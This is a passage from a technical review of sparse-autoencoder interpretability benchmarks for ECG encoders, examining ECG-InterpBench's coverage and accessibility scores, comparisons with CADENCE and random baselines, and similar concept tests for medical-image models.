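ECG-InterpBench, Duan's benchmark of six ECG encoders, counts a measurement as covered if its correlation with its best single feature is at least 0.20, positive or negative, in patients whose data were not used to choose the feature. Coverage is the share of measurements on the concept list that meet this minimum. Accessibility is the average absolute value of the same correlations, whether or not they reach 0.20. CADENCE, by Duan and colleagues, does not set a minimum correlation.

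### Six encoders, 450 dictionaries

The encoders are CARDIAC-FM, CSFM, ECG-FM, ECG-JEPA, HuBERT-ECG and ST-MEM. Their pretraining differs. For example, HuBERT-ECG learned to assign hidden stretches of signal to clusters, while CARDIAC-FM learned from ECGs and MRI scans of the heart.

The size of an SAE affects its scores, so an encoder could look better only because its SAE suited the test. Duan therefore trained the same set of SAEs for every encoder:

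- **Depth:** five layers, spaced as evenly as possible from the first to the last.
- **Width:** 768, 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 features.
- **Sparsity:** 96 active features on average, whatever the width.
- **Seed:** three training runs for each combination.

All six encoders have layers of 768 units, so each encoder's dictionaries are 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as its layers. There are 450 SAEs in total, 75 per encoder.

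### From correlations to a score

The concept list has 49 measurements from PTB-XL+. For each SAE and each concept c, the calculation is:

1. Correlate every feature with the concept on the same 4,096 training ECGs.
2. Keep the feature with the largest absolute correlation, j*.
3. Correlate that feature with the concept on the 3,325 test ECGs. Call the result r_c.

In symbols:

j* = the feature j with the largest |r_train(j, c)|

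accessibility = (1/49) × Σ_c |r_c|

coverage = (1/49) × (number of concepts with |r_c| ≥ 0.20)

Choosing the feature on training data avoids CADENCE's bias towards features that do well by chance. If the 24,576 features in the widest dictionary were independent of each other and unrelated to a concept, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.07 on the training ECGs by chance. On the test ECGs, its correlation would be around zero, with a standard error of 0.017, so a concept would almost never reach 0.20 by chance.

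A correlation of 0.20 is weak and accounts for only 4% of the variation in the measurement. If QRS durations have a standard deviation of 20 ms, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 20 ms. Predicting from a feature that just meets the 0.20 threshold reduces that error to 19.6 ms, a difference too small for a cardiologist to notice. Duan calls 0.20 a descriptive operating point and does not claim that it marks strong alignment.

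Each encoder now has a score for every width, and Duan combines them into one average on a logarithmic scale. If E is the width of the dictionary divided by the width of the layer, and m(E) is the score at that width, the average is

(1/ln 32) × ∫ m(E) d(ln E), from E = 1 to E = 32

Duan joins the five measured points with straight lines, which gives

0.2 m(1) + 0.3 m(4) + 0.2 m(8) + 0.2 m(16) + 0.1 m(32)

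On this logarithmic scale, every doubling of the dictionary counts equally, whereas on a linear scale the step from 16 to 32 would make up half of the total. In the repeat on MIMIC-IV-ECG, for example, the six encoders' average coverage at the five widths was 0.710, 0.624, 0.632, 0.637 and 0.627, which combine to 0.646. Duan calls this average an AUC (area under the curve), but it is unrelated to the AUROC. The final score also averages over the five depths and three seeds.

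In that example, the narrowest dictionary has the highest coverage, probably partly because features in a wide dictionary activate less often. With 96 active at a time, the average feature is active in one case in eight in the narrowest dictionary and one in 256 in the widest. If QRS durations are normally distributed, an on/off feature that activates for the widest eighth of QRS complexes has a correlation of 0.62 with duration. One that activates for the widest 256th has a correlation of only 0.19 and fails, even though it identifies extremely wide complexes without error. The measured drop is much smaller, probably because features vary a lot in how often they activate and the search picks the best one.

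### How the pass mark changes the order

The table shows invented test correlations for two models and five concepts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| QRS duration | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| PR interval | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| R-wave amplitude | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| QRS axis | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Accessibility | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Coverage at 0.2 | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Coverage at 0.4 | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% |
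| Coverage at 0.6 | 0/5 = 0% | 2/5 = 40% |

Model A has weak features for all five concepts, while model B has stronger features for three and almost nothing for the other two. Model A therefore leads at a pass mark of 0.2, and model B leads at 0.4 and 0.6. Model B also scores higher on accessibility, because a correlation of 0.70 adds more to the average than one of 0.22.

A small change in the score of a concept near the pass mark can also change coverage a lot. If the QRS axis scored 0.19 instead of 0.22 in model A, coverage at a pass mark of 0.2 would drop from 100% to 80%, while accessibility would drop by less than 0.01.

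### Results on PTB-XL

The real scores on PTB-XL show a similar split. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Encoder | Coverage | Accessibility | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.806 [0.772, 0.821] | 0.331 [0.322, 0.339] | 0.936 [0.936, 0.937] |
| ECG-FM | 0.788 [0.753, 0.806] | 0.331 [0.322, 0.340] | 0.940 [0.939, 0.940] |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.772 [0.761, 0.794] | 0.351 [0.343, 0.359] | 0.972 [0.972, 0.972] |
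| ST-MEM | 0.726 [0.690, 0.750] | 0.314 [0.304, 0.325] | 0.916 [0.915, 0.917] |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.663 [0.620, 0.702] | 0.272 [0.258, 0.285] | 0.985 [0.985, 0.985] |
| CSFM | 0.659 [0.613, 0.682] | 0.266 [0.255, 0.277] | 0.964 [0.963, 0.965] |

CARDIAC-FM has the highest coverage and ECG-JEPA the highest accessibility, so they resemble models A and B. The SAEs for HuBERT-ECG reconstruct its layers best, but that encoder ranks second to last on both concept scores.

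A coverage of 0.806 means about 39 or 40 of the 49 concepts, and 0.659 means about 32. CARDIAC-FM leads ECG-FM by less than one concept. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of the 15 differences between pairs of encoders were significant for coverage, and 13 of 15 were significant for accessibility.

The intervals come from resampling the test patients 2,000 times while holding the encoders, the SAEs and the chosen features fixed. They therefore reflect the variation expected with other patients from the same source, but not the variation from training new SAEs or using a different list of concepts.

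Duan reports that heart rate, QRS duration, whether the recording has a P wave, and the average time between beats are among the concepts ECG-JEPA captures best. Heart rate and the time between beats are almost the same measurement, since one determines the other, so an encoder that represents heart rate well gets credit for two of the 49 concepts.

Duan also averaged each concept's correlation over all widths, depths and seeds. For ECG-JEPA, 26 of the 49 averages (53%) are at least 0.40, eight (16%) are at least 0.50 and four (8%) are at least 0.60. These percentages suggest how quickly ECG-JEPA's 77% coverage score would fall with a stricter pass mark, although they are not quite coverage scores themselves, because Duan averaged before applying the pass mark instead of after. Even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation. Duan does not report the same counts for the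 other encoders, so it is unclear which encoder would score highest at 0.40.

### Other widths and another sparsity setting

Duan compares rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six encoders form 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.73 means that 13 pairs are in the same order and 2 are in the opposite order, since (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

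The first comparison is between the five widths, and the second changes the sparsity. In the main benchmark, 96 features are active at every width. Duan also trained a set of SAEs, at the middle depth only, in which the number of active features grows with dictionary size, from 12 in the narrowest to 384 in the widest. The table converts the published τ values into swapped pairs.

| Score | Between widths: median, worst | Between sparsity settings: median, worst |
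|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Accessibility | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Coverage | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |

The reconstruction ranking hardly depends on the SAE. The coverage ranking is less stable: at a width of 12,288, four of the 15 pairs change order when only the sparsity changes. At a width of 6,144, the two sets have identical settings, but separately trained SAEs differed by up to 0.027 on the benchmark's scores. CARDIAC-FM leads ECG-FM by 0.018. An average over 75 SAEs varies less than a single result, but a gap this small is a poor reason to prefer one encoder over the other.

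Averaging over depths also hides differences between layers. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the six encoders' average coverage was 0.640 in the first of the five layers, rose to 0.692 three quarters of the way through and fell to 0.546 in the last. Hospitals that attach a classifier to a frozen encoder usually attach it to the last layer, so the overall score may overstate coverage in the layer they would use.

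### The repeat on MIMIC-IV-ECG

Duan repeated all 450 SAE runs on 100,000 ECGs from 48,491 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, with 19,972 ECGs in the test set. HuBERT-ECG again led in reconstruction (0.990) and ECG-JEPA in accessibility (0.324), but the leader in coverage changed.

| Encoder | Coverage, PTB-XL (49 concepts) | Coverage, MIMIC-IV-ECG (7 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.806 | 0.674 |
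| ECG-FM | 0.788 | 0.625 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| ST-MEM | 0.726 | 0.600 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.663 | 0.610 |
| CSFM | 0.659 | 0.582 |

The seven concepts are heart rate, QRS duration, the PR interval, an approximate QT interval, and the overall amplitudes of the R wave, ST segment and T wave. Each concept accounts for 14 percentage points of the score, so ECG-JEPA's seemingly large lead over CARDIAC-FM is three quarters of a concept on average. The interval for ECG-JEPA's score, 0.740 to 0.806, is wide for a test set of almost 20,000 ECGs.

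ECG-JEPA moves to the top and HuBERT-ECG overtakes ST-MEM, but the order is otherwise unchanged. ECG-JEPA may lead here because the concept list is shorter, because the patients and recorders are different, or because nearly half of the records have missing measurements. Scoring PTB-XL on the closest equivalents of the same seven concepts would help to separate these explanations and would need no new SAEs. Duan does not report such a test.

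### Giving every encoder the same input

The encoders also receive different versions of each ECG. ECG-JEPA takes eight leads and the others take twelve. ST-MEM uses nine seconds from the middle of the recording. An encoder could therefore score badly because of its input rather than what it learned.

To check this, Duan prepared the PTB-XL recordings in three further ways: with a common set of leads, with a common length and sampling rate, and with both. Using common leads loses little information because four of the twelve can be calculated from the others. For example, lead III is lead II minus lead I. The check used the last layer's own units instead of SAE features.

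Using common leads changed no encoder's average correlation by more than 0.0006. Using a common recording length and sampling rate lowered ST-MEM's average by 0.013, ECG-FM's by 0.005 and CARDIAC-FM's by 0.006. Neither change altered the ranking of the six encoders by average correlation.

The main results order the models differently. CARDIAC-FM has the lowest average correlation in the last layer's units, 0.2922, just below HuBERT-ECG, but it is near the top when Duan averages SAE features over all depths. The check is good evidence that leads and sampling matter little in the last layer, but it does not test the main ranking directly. It also rescales every lead in all three new versions, so it cannot measure how much worse the encoders do on amplitudes because they never receive the original voltage.

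### Other scores that resemble coverage

Some researchers take the best feature's score for each concept and average these scores over the concept list, as in accessibility, but with a different statistic. CADENCE uses the AUROC. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) call this kind of average "coverage" in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, and looked for features that match facts about the board, such as a knight on a certain square. They treat a feature as "on" when its activation is above a set fraction of its maximum, and compute its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of cases it finds. Their coverage is the average of each concept's best F1 score. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts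 have perfect features and the other half have none, or that every concept has a mediocre one.

The choice of statistic alone can greatly change the score. The left bundle branch block feature in CADENCE has an AUROC of 0.979. If its values are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, as assumed earlier, its best F1 score would be about 0.73 and its correlation with the diagnosis about 0.50.

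These statistics also respond differently to rare diagnoses. Under the same assumption, a feature with an AUROC of 0.88 has a correlation of 0.64 with a diagnosis that half of the patients have. The correlation drops to 0.34 if 5% have it and to 0.16 if 1% do. A correlation of 0.16 fails Duan's pass mark, even though the feature separates patients with and without the diagnosis equally well in all three cases. CADENCE's average of 0.88 therefore can't be converted into a coverage score or meaningfully compared with CARDIAC-FM's 0.806.

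Other papers report percentages of features instead of percentages of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) checks whether each feature in models of patient records responds mainly to one category, such as laboratory tests or medication. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests features of an intensive-care model for an association with death. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies satellite data and counts how many of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, each feature matches.

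| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duan | concepts whose best feature reaches a correlation of 0.20 | 66–81% |
| *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* | combinations of model, task and EEG feature that a probe can decode | 90% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* | features with over half of their activations in one category | 92% |
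| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* | features significantly associated with death | 80% |
| Benson and colleagues | features that match at most one group of concepts | 88% |

Coverage can be very low even when most features match a concept. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features and the concept list has ten entries. If 90 features follow heart rate and the other ten follow nothing, 90% of the features match a concept, but coverage is 10% because only one of the ten concepts is matched. The satellite result is even further from a measure of coverage, because the features that match "at most one" group include those that match none, and most of the features match none.

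The mortality figure of 80% means that 385 of 479 features were associated with a single outcome, death. About 24 would pass by chance if none were associated with it. These percentages also depend on the pass mark. In the patient-record model, the share of features that pass falls from 92% to 62% if a feature must have over 80% of its activations in one category.

The EEG percentage concerns clinical measurements, but a probe may combine every unit in a layer. That is a much easier test to pass than finding one feature, as the results for left ventricular hypertrophy in CADENCE showed. The percentage also depends on the choice of denominator. All 63 EEG features were decodable in at least one combination of model and task, so the same results could be reported as 100%.

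Wesp and colleagues report that ten features recover 87.8% of a scan model's performance. This percentage is the AUROC from the ten features divided by the full representation's AUROC of 0.907, so it measures relative performance, not coverage. Random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would already recover 55%.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses a geometric measure of coverage that does not require features to match concepts in meaning. The score tends to rise when a dictionary's directions are more spread out, and random dictionaries consistently scored higher than trained ones.

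## What the score is worth against simpler baselines

The table compares ECG-InterpBench's pass mark, a correlation of 0.20, with higher correlations. It gives the typical error in predicting QRS duration at each correlation, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 ms. The last column gives the probability that a prediction from the feature correctly orders two randomly chosen patients by QRS duration, if the feature and the durations are normally distributed.

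| Correlation | Variation explained | Typical error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.0 ms | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 19.6 ms | 56% |
| 0.34 | 12% | 18.8 ms | 61% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 16.0 ms | 70% |
| 0.77 | 59% | 12.8 ms | 78% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 8.7 ms | 86% |

A feature that barely passes therefore orders patients by QRS duration only slightly better than chance. The benchmark's single-feature averages are not far above this. With 6,144 features per dictionary, the best single features averaged 0.34 for ECG-JEPA, the highest of any encoder, while linear probes on all the units of a layer averaged 0.77 for ECG-FM.

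Even a weak correlation can be evidence that an encoder or an SAE has learned something, but only if it is higher than researchers would get without any learning.

### Luck and random directions

Luck does not plausibly explain high coverage, because the best of thousands of unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.07 on the training ECGs and about zero in the test patients. Reaching 0.20 on the training ECGs by luck would take roughly 10³⁵ features. Duan and colleagues ran a similar control in CADENCE with features made of random noise, and those features stayed at an AUROC of about 0.5.

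Random directions through a trained encoder are much harder to beat, because they use whatever the encoder has computed. In the two-unit layer described at the beginning, unit A is the height of the trace plus the QRS duration, and unit B is the height minus the duration. A random direction with weights 0.6 and −0.8 would give 1.4 times the duration minus 0.2 times the height, which follows the duration much better than either unit does.

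In a layer with 768 units, a random direction is less likely to correlate strongly with a measurement by chance than in a smaller one, but a dictionary contains thousands of directions to test. Suppose one direction in the layer gives the QRS duration exactly. If the layer's variation is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the best of 6,144 random directions will have a correlation of about 0.14 with the duration. If the layer varies along only 50 independent directions, the best will reach about 0.5.

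Duan tested a baseline of random directions, drawing 6,144 for each encoder and layer and applying the same BatchTopK rule as in the SAEs. He then chose and scored the best direction for each measurement just as he did with trained features, and averaged the results over 20 random dictionaries. The choice of the best direction is the only part of this baseline that comes from training.

### Units, features and random directions compared

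The first table gives the average correlation over the 49 measurements and five layers. The first four columns of numbers show results from ridge regressions that combine several units or features, and the last three use a single unit or feature.

| Encoder | All units | All features | 16 features | 4 features | Best unit | Best feature | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
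| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.410 | 0.341 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.513 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.535 | 0.430 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.412 | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.474 | 0.391 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

The second table gives the coverage at a correlation of 0.20.

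| Encoder | Best unit | Best feature | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.927 | 0.796 | 0.591 |
| CSFM | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.480 |
| ECG-FM | 0.943 | 0.778 | 0.634 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.910 | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.776 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| ST-MEM | 0.886 | 0.714 | 0.572 |

Random directions cover 48% to 70% of the measurements, so most of the coverage score can be reached without training an SAE. Training the SAE adds about ten of the 49 measurements for CARDIAC-FM but only three for ECG-JEPA. Random directions in ECG-JEPA cover more measurements than the trained SAE features of CSFM or HuBERT-ECG. So a coverage of 70% on its own is not evidence that the SAE has learned anything.

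The trained features still beat the random directions consistently. Depending on the encoder, they had the higher correlation in 79% to 88% of measurement-layer combinations. The average gain in correlation was between 0.034 and 0.088.

Single units have higher coverage than either SAE features or random directions, at 74% to 94%, even though there are only 768 units to choose from. Duan discusses the features' margin over random directions but not the units' lead over the features. Ranking the encoders by unit coverage gives almost the same order as ranking them by feature coverage, with only two of the 15 pairs reversed, so someone who only wants to compare encoders could skip the SAEs.

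Sparsity probably explains part of the units' lead, and it may also lower the coverage of wide dictionaries. Only one feature in 64 is active at a time, and even an on/off feature that activates for exactly the widest 64th of QRS complexes has a correlation of only 0.32 with QRS duration. A unit has a different value in nearly every ECG. The random directions have the same limitation as the features, so comparing those two is fair, but comparing features with units favours the units, at least for measurements that vary continuously.

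The largest gap in the first table is between one feature and a whole layer. Based on the squared averages, a probe on all units accounts for roughly 42% to 59% of a measurement's variation, and the best feature for roughly 7% to 12%. Even 16 features together reach at most 0.54. Most of these measurements can be decoded from the whole layer but are only weakly localised in individual features, which a coverage score of 80% does not show.

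### Why CADENCE found the opposite

CADENCE found that features do better than units. In the last layer of CSFM, the average AUROC for the 16 diagnoses was 0.88 for features and 0.78 for units. For the three interval cut-offs, it was 0.90 for features and 0.83 for units. ECG-InterpBench found that units do better in the same encoder, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for features. Duan is first author on both papers, and neither mentions the other.

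The choice of encoder cannot be the reason, because both papers tested CSFM. The dataset and the use of AUROC can't be the whole reason either, because features also led at every layer when Duan and colleagues scored the 49 PTB-XL measurements with rank correlation. Duan used Pearson's correlation, which depends on the values themselves and not just their order. That difference could matter for features with a few extreme values, but neither paper reports both statistics.

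The choice of layer accounts for some of the disagreement. The averages below come from the individual results for the 16 diagnoses in CADENCE.

| Layer | Best feature | Best unit | Diagnoses where the unit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.736 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.757 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.776 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.797 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.882 | 0.784 | 0 |

Duan and colleagues write that features score higher than units at every layer for diagnoses, but in their own figures this is not true of the first layer. ECG-InterpBench averages over five layers, including the early ones, which lowers the features' lead. Averaging would not reverse the lead, because features are still ahead by about 0.05 when the results in this table are averaged over the same five layers.

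Picking the best match on the test ECGs also favours features, because there are 8,192 of them and only 768 units, but the advantage is small. For ST depression, luck alone could bring the best feature to an AUROC of about 0.58 and the best unit to about 0.57. The features' lead in the last layer is about ten times that difference.

The two papers also appear to differ in how they reduce a recording to one number per feature. CADENCE takes each feature's maximum over the tokens. It averages the units over all tokens for its probes, and presumably does the same when it scores single units, although the paper doesn't specify this. ECG-InterpBench appears to reduce each recording to one list of 768 numbers before applying the SAE, but it doesn't describe this step.

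The consequences could be large. In both papers, the average feature is active one time in 64 (128 of 8,192 features and 96 of 6,144). In CADENCE, the average feature is active on about 19 of the 1,200 tokens in each ECG, so its maximum can vary from patient to patient. In ECG-InterpBench, the average feature is zero in 63 of 64 ECGs.

Averaging mixes the twelve leads, which may also put the units in CADENCE at a disadvantage. In the last layer, the features' advantage over the units is largest for left axis deviation, anterior infarction and inferior infarction (0.19 each), which all depend on which leads show a change. It is smallest for atrial flutter (0.02) and sinus bradycardia (0.03), which are visible in most leads. Averaging could explain this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if the SAE had separated lead-specific shapes that the units mix together.

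In CADENCE, probes on all sparse autoencoder (SAE) features beat probes on all units, with an AUROC of 0.946 against 0.929. In ECG-InterpBench, they do worse for every encoder. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information about the patient. The gain in CADENCE must come from how the information is given to the probe, for example as a maximum instead of an average.

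Neither paper tests whether features beat units under both ways of measuring. This would mean scoring the units and features of the same layer twice, once with averages and once with maxima, and choosing the best ones on training patients each time. CADENCE would not need a new SAE for this. Until the test is done, the finding that features beat units holds for only one way of measuring. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue more generally that researchers should treat the choice between units, features and whole populations of units as a hypothesis to test.

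In ECG-InterpBench, features may be better than units for changing one measurement alone, although units may be better for detecting it. Duan changed the last layer's activations through either five features or five units so that a fixed readout of one measurement rose by a set amount, then recorded how much the readouts for other kinds of measurement changed. In CSFM, the typical unintended change was 2.1 times the intended one with units and 0.9 times with features. Features also caused smaller unintended changes in the other four encoders that qualified. But only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements per encoder met the conditions for the test, and ECG-FM did not qualify at all.

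### Correlated measurements count more than once

Coverage counts the 49 measurements as if they were independent, but many are correlated. The QT interval includes the QRS complex, for example, so a wider QRS complex tends to lengthen it. Suppose QRS duration and the QT interval have a correlation of 0.5, and a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with QRS duration but contains no other information about the QT interval. Its correlation with the QT interval is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The feature passes for both measurements, so the score counts two concepts although the model represents one.

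By the same arithmetic, this feature would cover every measurement that has a correlation above 0.33 with QRS duration. Random directions probably cover so much partly because a single direction that happens to track QRS duration or heart rate can be counted as covering several measurements at once.

Partial correlation is one remedy. It measures how closely the feature follows the QT interval among patients with the same QRS duration. If F is the feature, T the QT interval and Q the QRS duration, then

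partial r = (r(F,T) − r(F,Q) × r(Q,T)) / √((1 − r(F,Q)²)(1 − r(Q,T)²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.30, so the partial correlation is zero and the QT interval no longer counts. A feature with a correlation of 0.45 with the QT interval would have a partial correlation of 0.15/√(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.22 and would still pass.

Controlling for other measurements can mislead when two are near-duplicates, such as heart rate and the average time between beats. Controlling for one removes almost all of the variation in the other, so a model that represents heart rate perfectly could fail the test for both. Researchers should merge such duplicates before testing.

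Errors in the reference values also prevent the partial correlation from removing all of the overlap. If the software's QRS durations correlate at 0.9 with the true ones, the partial correlation in the first example is 0.08 instead of zero. This is harmless at a pass mark of 0.20, but less accurate software or more closely related measurements would leave more overlap.

Duan reports neither partial correlations nor the number of different features behind the 49 best matches, though the second would be easy to add. The coverage score would look quite different if 15 features accounted for all the passes than if 40 did. Double counting raises the scores of all six encoders, so it probably distorts the percentages more than the ranking.

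### Interpretable features from random networks

Research on language models has raised a broader doubt about SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As in CADENCE, a language model described each feature and then tested the description on new examples. In this study, it judged whether highlighted words were the ones that had activated the feature.

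In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred. The descriptions probably scored well for the random copies because text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random layers preserve much of this structure. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

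Heap and colleagues also found a difference that these scores miss. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while features from the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The researchers argue only that a high average score for the descriptions does not prove learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

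The same doubt applies to the descriptions in CADENCE. Many refer to a small part of the waveform, such as a deflection just before the QRS complex in one lead. An untrained encoder might also yield features like these, because the deflection is already in the ECG.

SAEs did better in Karvonen and colleagues' analysis of models of chess games, where they recovered much more of the board's structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its rare elements, words, already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. ECGs could resemble either case, since a pacemaker spike is a rare and distinctive shape in the signal, but an irregular rhythm shows up only when beats are compared with each other.

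Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
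- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on the main comparisons. They scored 0.87 for interpretable descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing a fact in the model without changing related facts. These results are weaker evidence against trained SAEs than they appear, because the closest matches came mainly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions aren't really random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a completely different, meaningful direction. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at editing, at around 0.6, and explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE.

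However, the restricted versions did well on the test most like coverage, in which researchers pick the single best feature for a concept and use it to classify texts. At one sparsity setting, the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder both reached 0.70 accuracy, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate such scores, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept. Duan's random directions show the same effect in ECG encoders.

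Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. BatchTopK, the type of SAE used in both ECG papers, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, almost all of them among the most common. An ECG dictionary could miss rare diagnoses for the same reason. However, the experiment packed 32 features into each dimension and made them independent of each other, and neither condition necessarily holds for an ECG encoder.

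Like Heap and colleagues, they present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They propose that a dictionary should clearly beat its random counterparts before anyone treats its features as meaningful. The ECG dictionaries meet that standard by a modest margin. Neither ECG paper reports SAEs trained on an encoder with random weights, so it is unknown how much of the dictionaries' coverage depends on pretraining. That comparison seems worth making because the untrained network matched leading ECG encoders under linear probes.

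## Concept tests on medical images and patient records

Researchers who study models of medical images rarely have a number to correlate with each feature, because a CT scanner doesn't report the size of a tumour or the amount of fluid around a lung the way an ECG machine reports a QRS duration for every recording. They instead compare features with organ outlines, yes-or-no labels or text, and a person or another model has to judge whether they match. Patient records, by contrast, contain many numbers, such as blood pressures and sodium levels.

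### Overlap with an outlined region

Network dissection is the ancestor of these tests. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for networks trained on photographs. They took pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, marked the region where a unit was most active, and measured how well this region matched each outline. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |A ∩ L| / Σ |A ∪ L|

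Here, A is the set of pixels where the unit is active, L is the set of pixels inside the concept's outline, and the sums run over all pictures. Suppose the liver covers 5,000 pixels of a CT slice and a unit is active on 4,000 pixels, 3,000 of them in the liver. The two regions share 3,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.5.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as active only where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and they accepted an IoU above 0.04 as a match. The first rule limits the IoU, so 0.04 is a stricter threshold than it looks. If the liver fills 5% of all pixels, a unit that is active only in the liver covers a tenth of it, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1. The test therefore favours small structures, and a match doesn't mean that the unit outlines the whole organ.

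Network dissection also requires that a unit's activity can be located in the image. Many medical encoders return a single list of numbers for the whole image, so there is no active region to compare with an outline.

### Which organs a feature's images share

Wesp and colleagues faced this problem with CT and MRI. They trained SAEs on BiomedParse, an encoder trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, an encoder trained on general images. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 scans at ten institutions and held out three institutions for testing. The best SAE reached an R² of 0.941 for BiomedParse and 0.841 for DINOv3. The result mentioned earlier, in which ten features recovered 87.8% of performance, was for BiomedParse on anatomy tasks.

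The researchers reduced the dataset's organ outlines to a list of the organs visible in each slice. For every feature, they took the ten slices that activated it most and compared them in pairs. The similarity of a pair is the number of organs in both slices divided by the number in at least one. If one slice shows the liver, stomach and spleen and another shows the liver, stomach and right kidney, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The feature's coherence is the average similarity over all 45 pairs.

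Wesp and colleagues multiply coherence by specificity, which is higher when fewer organs appear in the ten slices:

specificity = 1 − H / log 121

H is the entropy of the organ counts, and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten slices show the same four organs, the coherence is 1 and the specificity is 0.71. If they all show the same 20 organs, the coherence is still 1 but the specificity is 0.38. The combined score therefore favours features for parts of the body where the dataset has few labels.

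A feature counted as coherent if its coherence was higher than the average for random sets of ten slices. In the selected dictionaries of 8,192 features, 3,682 passed for BiomedParse and 3,577 for DINOv3, so over half of each dictionary failed or never activated. The test is lenient, because a feature whose top slices were chosen at random would beat the average about half the time. Neighbouring slices also make passing easier, because each scan contributes almost 500 slices on average and ten adjacent slices from one patient show nearly the same organs. Wesp and colleagues describe no limit on how many of a feature's top ten slices may come from one scan.

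Unlike the ECG papers, the study includes a control in which SAEs are trained on an encoder with random weights. Those SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but their features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 on the anatomy tasks, compared with about 0.82 for the best dictionary for the trained BiomedParse encoder. This is good evidence that the useful features depend on pretraining, and that a high R² is a poor guide to whether features are meaningful. The coherence-based score separates the two encoders less clearly. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random encoder and from 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse, so the worst dictionaries for the trained encoder scored as low as the worst ones for the random encoder. DINOv3 scored 0.36 to 0.71, despite having no medical focus.

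None of these tests checks whether features represent a measurement, so a feature that tracks the size of the liver could get the same score as one that only detects its presence. The outlines could also be used to calculate each organ's area in each slice. Correlating features with that area would be the closest equivalent to the test for QRS duration.

### Descriptions that language models write and judge

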